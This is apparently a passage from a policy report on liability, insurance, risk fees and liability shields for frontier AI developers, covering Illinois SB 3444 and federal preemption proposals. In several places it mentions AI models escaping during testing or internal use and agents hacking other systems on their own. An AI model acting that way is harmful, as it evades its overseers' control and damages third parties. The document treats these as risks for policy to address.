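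| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the primary policy. It covers injury, property damage and some environmental cleanup outside the plant. Operators pay for the second layer only if an accident costs more than the primary policy can cover. According to the American Nuclear Society, they then pay in annual instalments, whether or not the accident was at their own plant. The total of the two layers is also the limit on liability, so if an accident caused $100 billion of harm, victims would depend on Congress for about $84 billion.

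The Act channels liability to the operator. The operator's coverage pays even if a faulty part caused the accident, so suppliers do not each need a nuclear policy. This avoids much duplicate insurance and litigation, but it also gives suppliers less reason to fear a suit over a defective part.

ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those it rates as less safe. According to Trout, its ratings correlate with those of the regulator and the industry's safety body. Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, insurers charge extra when they are unsure about a risk, so their premiums may have implied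 more accidents than they expected.

Insurance helped people near Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after the partial meltdown in 1979, though it did not prevent the accident. According to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, insurers immediately advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the primary layer, which was then $140 million.

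Congress had added the shared second layer in 1975, which gave every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. But operators began policing one another effectively only after the accident, when they created a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer requires its members to belong to the safety body, whose inspections affect their premiums. The safety body once helped remove a plant owner's two top executives by passing warnings that the company had not heeded to its board and the regulator.

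Serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers part of the credit. Their contribution is hard to determine because the government also tightened regulation after Three Mile Island and could close an unsafe plant. The history is better evidence that a mutual can work alongside a strong regulator than that it can replace one.

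Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout suggests that a limit far above $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful. But doing less may be the right response to a very dangerous technology, which is one of Weil's main reasons for preferring strict liability to negligence.

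AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that make insurance harder. An inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, while a developer may replace its most advanced model within months. There are far fewer leading developers than reactors, so if six developers had to provide the $15 billion in the second layer, each would owe $2.5 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor.

### The cyber-insurance record

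Cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware, may be a closer comparison. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that cyber insurers have mostly failed to make their customers more secure, despite more than two decades of trying.

Insurers had little information because companies did not have to report most cyberattacks other than breaches of personal data. Past claims were also a poor guide because attackers kept changing their methods. An unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

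Insurers mostly judged a company's security by long questionnaires, which often missed technical details such as how the company had set up its encryption. More thorough checks might have driven customers to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often got no discount.

Insurers also lacked good evidence on which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. Avoiding a record reduced the customer's liability but didn't make the next attack less likely.

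Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still for insurers. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never find out. Experts do not agree on the best safeguards, and a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For most other AI risks, they would start with laws requiring companies to report incidents, which would also help insurers.

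Trout replies that cyber insurers have learned from these failures. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they generally require a second login step besides a password. AI systems may also be easier to study than reactors were, since an insurer can cheaply test a model by trying to make it misbehave.

Trout adds that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which led employees to work from home on less secure systems.

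These figures show that cyber insurance is profitable, but they do not show that it makes customers safer. By Trout's own benchmark, a payout below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much. Trout accepts that insurers may be unable to tell careful developers from careless ones, but argues that crude premiums would still help. Premiums that rise with the size of a developer's business discourage the developer from expanding too fast, even if they do not reward each safeguard.

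That would be a benefit, but it depends on how the insurer measures size. A premium based on revenue would not reflect the risk from a dangerous model that a developer uses only for its own research. The computing power used in training would be a better measure, though still a rough one.

The two sides disagree less about Trout's narrow mandate than about ordinary insurance. The failures that Schwarcz and Wolff describe happened largely because insurers were competing for customers and did not want to annoy them. A mutual with no competitors would not have that problem, though it would still have to find out which safeguards work. Schwarcz has also accepted in earlier work that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

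### AI exclusions and new policies

Most insurance coverage of AI is unintentional. Business policies written before chatbots became common often neither mention AI nor exclude it, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favor. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that insurers have mostly not charged for this risk. Nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The report's contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though most contributors did not endorse every claim.

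Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box". Verisk, which writes standard policy terms that many US insurers use, has also prepared exclusions for generative AI. These changes affect businesses that use AI as well as the companies that develop it.

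Meanwhile, a market for dedicated AI insurance is emerging. Sellers include start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, and established companies such as Munich Re and Chubb. In late 2025 their products covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. Trout sees least need to mandate insurance for this kind of harm, since customers want it and companies are willing to sell it.

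Catastrophes are harder to insure. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. Google and Microsoft have captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company, but smaller companies may not be able to do the same.

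Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. For the worst disasters, they suggest arrangements such as a mutual insurer for developers and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They also suggest government backstops, in which the state covers losses too large for insurers.

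### The state as insurer of last resort

The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many insurers then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices enormously. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage. Lenders often required terrorism insurance, so construction projects stalled until the federal government agreed to share future losses.

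Trout proposes a permanent version of this for AI, in which the government would cover disasters too large for any insurer and charge developers for the risk in advance. A developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size, measured by computing power and adjusted for the efficiency of the training method.

A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. If the experts put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at one in a million, that disaster would add $5 million to the fee.

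Developers would want to give low estimates, and other experts might not try very hard. Trout would therefore pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts choose 1 in 10,000, but on average they predicted that only 20% would, everyone who chose it earns a bonus.

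The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. This makes an expert's honest answer the one most likely to be surprisingly common, provided most others answer honestly too. To protect the survey, Trout would make sure most respondents were independent experts, ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and fine anyone who colluded.

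Part of the money would go to safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. The formula would reward developers for agreeing on research that helps all of them.

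Trout prefers fees to Weil's punitive damages because developers would pay them whether or not a near miss had occurred, so the fees would also cover dangers that come without warning. Fees would involve less litigation and be easier to budget for, and developers would learn from the survey questions which risks to reduce.

Weil and Arnold object that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Weil's own formula needs a similar estimate, but a court would make it after an accident had provided some evidence. The Bayesian Truth Serum encourages experts to say what they believe, which doesn't help much if none of them knows the answer. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in a million. The ordinary average gives a fee of about $2.5 billion. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use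 for very small probabilities, gives about $158 million. Even if every expert were honest, the choice of average would change the fee about sixteenfold.

The fees might also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. But Trout's sample survey question is about the likelihood of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If that were the only basis for the fee, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one that used as much computing power. Experts could assess each developer separately, but they would need much more access to its models and security.

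Another objection is that a promise of public money could encourage developers to take more risk. Trout replies that developers can already expect some government help. After a large enough disaster, a government would find it hard to leave victims without relief or let an important industry collapse, and it currently charges developers nothing for that protection. A fee would at least make them pay for some of it.

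This argument works only if the government charges enough for the backstop. The US flood insurance program has struggled to set adequate prices, and the terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout cites evidence that the terrorism program has made insurers less careful than similar programs abroad have. AI developers would have a strong reason to lobby for low fees, and a government that wanted to keep its AI industry ahead of foreign rivals might agree.

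For human extinction the promise to pay would be worthless, and Trout describes the fee in that case as a tax on the risk.

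## Liability shields, safe harbours and federal preemption

Punitive damages, compulsory insurance and risk fees would all make developers pay for more of the risk they create, whereas liability shields would make them pay for less. A liability shield is a law that removes or limits liability that would otherwise exist. Different kinds of shield leave injured people in very different positions, though news reports tend to describe them all as immunity.

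### Five devices

Full immunity bars a class of claims, whatever precautions the company took. A safe harbour does this only for companies that meet stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. A cap lets victims sue but limits how much they can collect. Under a presumption of reasonable care, a court assumes that a company was careful if it followed an approved standard, and the plaintiff has to prove otherwise. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, Congress can end a tort claim by preempting the state law behind it, even without creating a federal rule to replace it.

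Suppose a developer's carelessness leads to $3 billion of harm.

| Device | What the victims could recover |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing |
| Safe harbour | Nothing if the developer met the conditions, otherwise up to $3 billion |
| Cap of $500 million | $500 million between them |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Up to $3 billion, if they can rebut the presumption |
| Preemption of state tort law | Nothing, unless federal law gives them a claim |

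A single law can use several of these devices, and the two best-known American shields do.

### Guns and vaccines

In the late 1990s, dozens of American cities and counties began suing gun makers over the costs of gun violence. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes other people commit with the companies' guns. The companies did not have to do anything new in return. The Act applies in state courts too, so it is both an immunity and a form of preemption.

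The Act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and in 2022 the company's insurers agreed to pay $73 million. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Act barred a suit by Mexico, which had accused gun makers of helping traffickers. A similar law for AI would probably end most of the litigation over the Florida State University shooting.

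The vaccine shield offers victims more. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine led two of its three American makers to stop selling it. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a compensation programme, funded by a tax on vaccines that is 75 cents per dose for most single-disease vaccines. People with vaccine injuries apply to the programme first and do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The programme pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Applicants who reject its decision can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue that the vaccine's design was defective. The law also presumes that a manufacturer's warnings were adequate if it followed federal labelling rules.

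Vaccine makers also need government approval before they can sell a vaccine, so the government still checks safety even though the makers are shielded from liability. AI developers in the United States need no such approval. A shield modelled on the vaccine law would therefore remove one of their incentives to be careful, without the regulation that partly replaces it for vaccine makers.

### Illinois SB 3444

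The clearest attempt to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophes is SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. Its safe harbour would protect a developer from liability for a "critical harm" from such a model if the developer had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

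The bill defines a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, acting without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Some news reports, including *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), instead list the development of a weapon of mass destruction as a third kind of critical harm, alongside casualties and property damage.

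Under this wording, the shield would probably not apply if human hackers used a model to do $2 billion of damage, because people had directed the attack. Oddly, it could apply if the model escaped and did the same damage by itself. One of Ramakrishnan's tests for a malfunction is much the same, but he would use it to help victims sue.

The conditions were easy to meet. The developer had to publish a "high-level summary" of how it tests models, secures them and responds to dangers. It had to follow this plan before releasing the model, then publish a summary of its test results at release. The bill set no safety standard that a model had to meet. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, and could skip the documents if they did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one they had already evaluated. A developer with a similar plan could also qualify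 by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

The timing of the conditions leaves gaps. A developer that followed its plan until release but then neglected to watch for criminal users would apparently keep its protection, unless the neglect was reckless. It is also unclear how the bill would treat a model that escaped during testing, before the developer could have published the report required at release.

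For critical harms, the shield would have replaced negligence, product liability and strict liability with a requirement to prove intent or recklessness. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. This is hard to prove, but perhaps less hard against AI developers than against most companies, because AI developers publish warnings about what their models can do. However, a developer that had followed a published safety plan would have a good argument that it had not ignored the risk.

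### Which harms the shield would cover

SB 3444 would not have changed liability for routine harms. The family of one person whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide could still have sued for negligence. The effect on larger harms depends on their size. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets and insurance has met the bill's conditions. Suppose also that each harm below has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening through the developer's carelessness, in one of the two ways the bill covers.

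| Harm | Expected harm | Expected liability without the shield | Expected liability with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, fewer than 100 casualties | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $500 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Human extinction | $8 trillion | Nothing | Nothing |

The shield would weaken deterrence most in the second row, where the developer could have paid for all the harm. In the third row, liability already covered only 1% of the expected harm, and in the last row there was none to remove. SB 3444 would therefore have mainly affected disasters that a large company could survive and pay for, even though it appears to be a bill about the most extreme risks.

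It would also have created a sudden drop in liability at 100 deaths. At $4 million per death, a careless developer would owe $396 million for 99 deaths but nothing for 100, so the families would go uncompensated because more people had died. A developer could not safely exploit the drop by letting an accident grow, since that would be reckless or worse.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics'

According to a WIRED article quoted in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*, OpenAI's support for SB 3444 was a change of strategy, because the company had mostly fought bills that would have made developers liable. A spokesperson told WIRED that laws like SB 3444 reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use them. Tolomia reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favour of a federal framework and against a "patchwork" of inconsistent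 state rules. SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

These arguments support the bill's transparency rules better than they support its shield. A state can require companies to publish safety plans without shielding them from liability, and if another state did so, the two states' publication rules would still be consistent.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That is an exaggeration, since developers would have stayed liable for recklessness and for smaller harms. Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected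 that fault usually does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous. Her objection assumes that courts would apply strict liability to AI, which they have not done. But the bill would also have protected developers more than ordinary negligence law does.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project told WIRED that 90% of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. He did not mention the bill's conditions when describing the question, so opposition to this bill may be lower than the poll suggests.

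SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Even if it had passed, it would have protected developers only where Illinois law governed the claim. People hurt in other states could generally have sued under their own states' laws, so the bill mattered mostly as a model that other legislatures might copy.

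### What Illinois considered and what it passed

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. According to the synopsis of *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), the bill would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection, and would have created a system for reporting safety incidents. According to Munis, developers would also have been liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Liability for emotional distress would have filled a gap in negligence law. The bill would have added liability for a routine harm, but for catastrophes it relied on transparency and existing tort law.

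Another bill in the same session, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have let people sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that made a "material and substantial change" to an AI system would have been liable as if it were the developer.

The law Illinois adopted, SB 315, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, but it does not let individuals sue over violations. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. A statute that creates no new right to sue does not by itself remove existing ones, though the headline of the Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* could give the impression that the law blocks lawsuits. The audits may help plaintiffs. If an auditor found that a developer was ignoring its own safety framework, a victim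 could use that finding as evidence of negligence.

### California and Florida

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that did not. Critical harms included serious harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. SB 3444 later borrowed this idea to shield developers from liability. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

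SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was closer to SB 3444. State-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and in an early version of the bill, certification gave the developer a defence against suits for injury and property damage. If the certifiers set high standards, this could be a stronger condition than requiring developers to publish their own plans. But developers could have chosen their certifier, which would have rewarded lenient ones. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

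California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not impose strict liability. A company can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

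### Liability bills in Congress

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI systems at work. According to PYMNTS, a developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails. The professional would stay responsible to the patient or client. Unlike SB 3444, the act concerns routine harms such as a wrong diagnosis. Its shield is also easier to defend, because a doctor can check a model's advice before acting on it and the patient can still sue the doctor, whereas victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would have no such professional between them and the model.

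The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead create a federal product liability claim and declare every AI system a product. Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. The harms covered include mental anguish and emotional distress (Reason, 2025). The committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the bill defines a developer as someone who builds an AI system for their own use or for a third party's, which might let someone sue over a model the developer never sold. The bill could not settle whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, since Congress cannot override the Constitution. Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act appears to have passed either chamber.

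After the July 2026 intrusions, senators debated liability for AI agents that hack other people's systems. Hawley's plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to impose civil and criminal liability for such incidents.

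Hawley's plan would use recklessness, the same standard that SB 3444 would have left in place for catastrophes, to create a new claim rather than limit existing ones. The claim could help victims such as Hugging Face, whose losses might otherwise count as purely financial. But it would do little about mistakes such as Anthropic's configuration error, which was careless but perhaps not reckless. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard designed for human criminals. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

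On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). By mid-October, the Trump administration had also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Who should pay remains an open question, and *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that it is especially hard to answer when a business has built its agent on an open model.

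### How much state law a federal bill would displace

A federal law can bar tort claims without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. Federal law prohibited states from adding their own safety requirements for such devices, and the Supreme Court held that this also barred his suit because a tort duty is a requirement. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court allowed state-law punitive damages for plutonium contamination, even though only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

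In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to an analysis from the Senate Commerce Committee, "regulating" includes the common law, so the ban would have blocked wrongful death and product liability suits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

More recent proposals mostly try to preserve tort claims. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would preserve common law remedies, including product liability claims. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

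Under the draft, judges could keep developing the law on AI, but state legislatures would have less freedom. A judge could decide that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous. If a state declared the same thing by passing the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer could argue that federal law preempted it because it was specifically about model development. A state law requiring developers to carry insurance might fail for the same reason. The limits on legislatures matter because American courts are unlikely to adopt proposals such as Weil's punitive damages without a statute.

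In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that pairs a duty of care for developers with partial preemption, though it might leave considerable room for general state laws (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). In September senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The senators called this a duty of care too, but an official would enforce it, and an injured person would still need a tort claim to get compensation.

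### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the bill "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal law already overrides state law. The Supreme Court reached opposite results about tort suits in these two areas, in *Silkwood* (nuclear safety) and *Riegel* (medical devices), so the bill's exact wording would be important.

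Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 315. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model. The draft would require the court to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking the model, but not the harm from leaving it available.

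The draft would therefore preserve damages but restrict court orders that prevent harm. This restriction might not matter much for a chatbot death, but it would matter more for a catastrophe that no developer could pay for. Such orders are already hard to get, however.

Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Cimino said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company wanted states to keep a role in regulating a lab's ability to shut down its models.

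### The case for shields

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues for limiting liability. He fears that judges could impose strict liability on AI without any legislature voting for it, and points out that only a statute could stop them. He would accept a regulator, or industry standards of good practice, in exchange for a safe harbour. For business customers, he suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk. But a contract cannot bind an outsider harmed by the model unless that person agrees to it, and Ball says the contracts would probably not cover catastrophes.

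Legal certainty is valuable to a company that might face juries in fifty states, but SB 3444 would have provided less of it than its supporters might hope. A jury could still have decided whether the developer had been reckless, and the developer could not have known in advance whether an accident would injure 99 people or 100, so it would have had to prepare for ordinary liability anyway.

Ball also argues that innovative technologies often have limited liability, and his examples include COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. These examples show that protected industries can thrive, but they don't show that the industries needed protection. The protection also isn't always complete. American launch companies must insure against harm to the public, and the government provides a backstop for larger losses.

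The childhood vaccines of the 1980s are better evidence that liability can drive out products that benefit outsiders, because companies stopped selling vaccines that also protected people who never bought them. Nothing comparable seems to have happened with AI. OpenAI kept releasing models while more than 20 suits against it were pending. The argument for a shield is also weaker when liability is based on negligence, because courts can already count benefits to outsiders. A free tool that helps hospitals repair their software might still deserve a narrow shield, because its developer earns no money from it to cover the cost of even mistaken lawsuits.

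A shield can also reward companies for disclosing dangers they would otherwise hide from plaintiffs. But SB 315 requires much of the same disclosure as SB 3444 without offering a shield. Rewards make more sense for information that a government cannot easily demand, such as a near miss that only the developer knows about. In aviation, pilots who promptly report their own accidental rule violations can often avoid a penalty, but the airline remains liable if passengers get hurt. Legislators could similarly keep a developer's voluntary safety reports out of court while leaving the developer liable for any harm.

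### The case against them

The main drawback of a shield is that it weakens deterrence. The best evidence comes from medicine, where many states have capped malpractice damages. The economists Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually rose after several states adopted caps, although other researchers have found little effect. Hospitals face claims constantly, so this evidence applies better to routine AI harms than to catastrophes. Ball himself thinks that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If he is right, a shield for catastrophes would weaken deterrence only slightly, but it would also do little to encourage innovation, since managers who ignore a risk do not hold back products because of it.

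Ball would pair a safe harbour for catastrophes with technical standards written to prevent them. SB 3444 contained no such standards. A legislature can set stricter conditions, as Ohio did in 2018. Its law gives companies a defence in some data breach lawsuits, but only if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. AI has fewer established standards to borrow, which makes a good safe harbour harder to write today and is also a reason not to grant one yet.

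Shields can also prevent the public from learning what went wrong. Lawsuits against tobacco companies uncovered millions of pages about what the companies knew about the dangers of smoking. Plaintiffs usually get a company's internal documents only after a judge has refused to dismiss their case. Under SB 3444, the victims of a critical harm could still have alleged recklessness, but they would have needed plausible facts to support the allegation before seeing the documents most likely to prove it.

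## Whether one set of rules can serve both purposes

Lawsuits over routine harms, such as deaths linked to chatbots, can make a catastrophe less likely only if the precautions they encourage also guard against catastrophes. Some precautions reduce the risk of both kinds of harm, and others reduce the risk of only one.

### Which precautions lawsuits reward

| Precaution | Effect on routine harm | Effect on tail risk |
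|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for incidents | Can catch a user planning suicide or fraud | Can catch a user planning a biological attack |
| Testing before release | Can show that a model encourages delusions | Can show that a model helps novices make weapons |
| Slower release | Leaves more time to fix problems | Leaves more time to fix problems |
| Age checks | Keep children away from unsuitable chatbots | Almost none |
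| Crisis messages | Direct suicidal users to help | Almost none |
| Securing model weights | Little | Makes a dangerous model harder to steal |
| Limits on internal use | Little | Give a model fewer chances to escape |

The table is simplified, especially on testing. Tests of how a model talks to suicidal teenagers don't show whether it can help someone grow a virus, and a developer worried mainly about lawsuits would concentrate on the first kind of test. Slower release is more broadly useful because it gives every team more time to look for problems.

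Today's tort suits give AI developers some reason to test more and release more slowly. According to Ramakrishnan, complaints against OpenAI allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. The suits also give developers reason to add age checks and crisis messages, which directly address the injuries in the complaints. They give developers hardly any reason to secure model weights or limit internal use. The suits that mention escaped agents, brought by Iowa and four nonprofit groups, rely mainly on consumer protection and unfair competition law.

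Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets and insurance can spend $10 million on either of two precautions. Better crisis messages would halve the $40 million a year it expects to pay over suicides. Better security for its model weights would halve a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The crisis messages would save the developer $20 million. The security would spare the public $250 million of expected harm but save the developer only $2.5 million, because it cannot lose more than $50 billion. If liability were its only motive, it would pay for the crisis messages but not the security.

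Developers have a commercial motive to guard their weights, since a rival could copy a stolen model. But that motive depends on the model's value to the company, not on the harm a thief could do. Weil also concedes that even a fully liable developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, and suggests combining security rules with direct government help.

A precaution against one kind of harm can increase the risk of the other. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) suggests that a developer facing liability might use a new model widely inside the company before releasing it. That could protect customers, but it would also give a poorly understood model more opportunities to escape.

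### How small cases could help with larger dangers

Routine suits may still help indirectly with catastrophic risk, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents about how a company makes decisions. One complaint against OpenAI alleges that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that the companies had cut testing short. If that is true, the same board might be just as lenient about a model that can help build weapons.

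Litigation has revealed such information in other industries. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private litigators contributed directly to the investigations that led to car recalls. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that lawyers in suits over social media addiction presented TikTok documents describing a "slot machine effect" in the app's design.

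Routine cases also produce precedents. If a court rules that a developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom a user attacks, the victims of a much larger attack can cite the ruling. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) adds that AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. But precedents can also favour developers, and they accumulate slowly because most viable claims settle and a suit that continues to judgment can take years or even decades.

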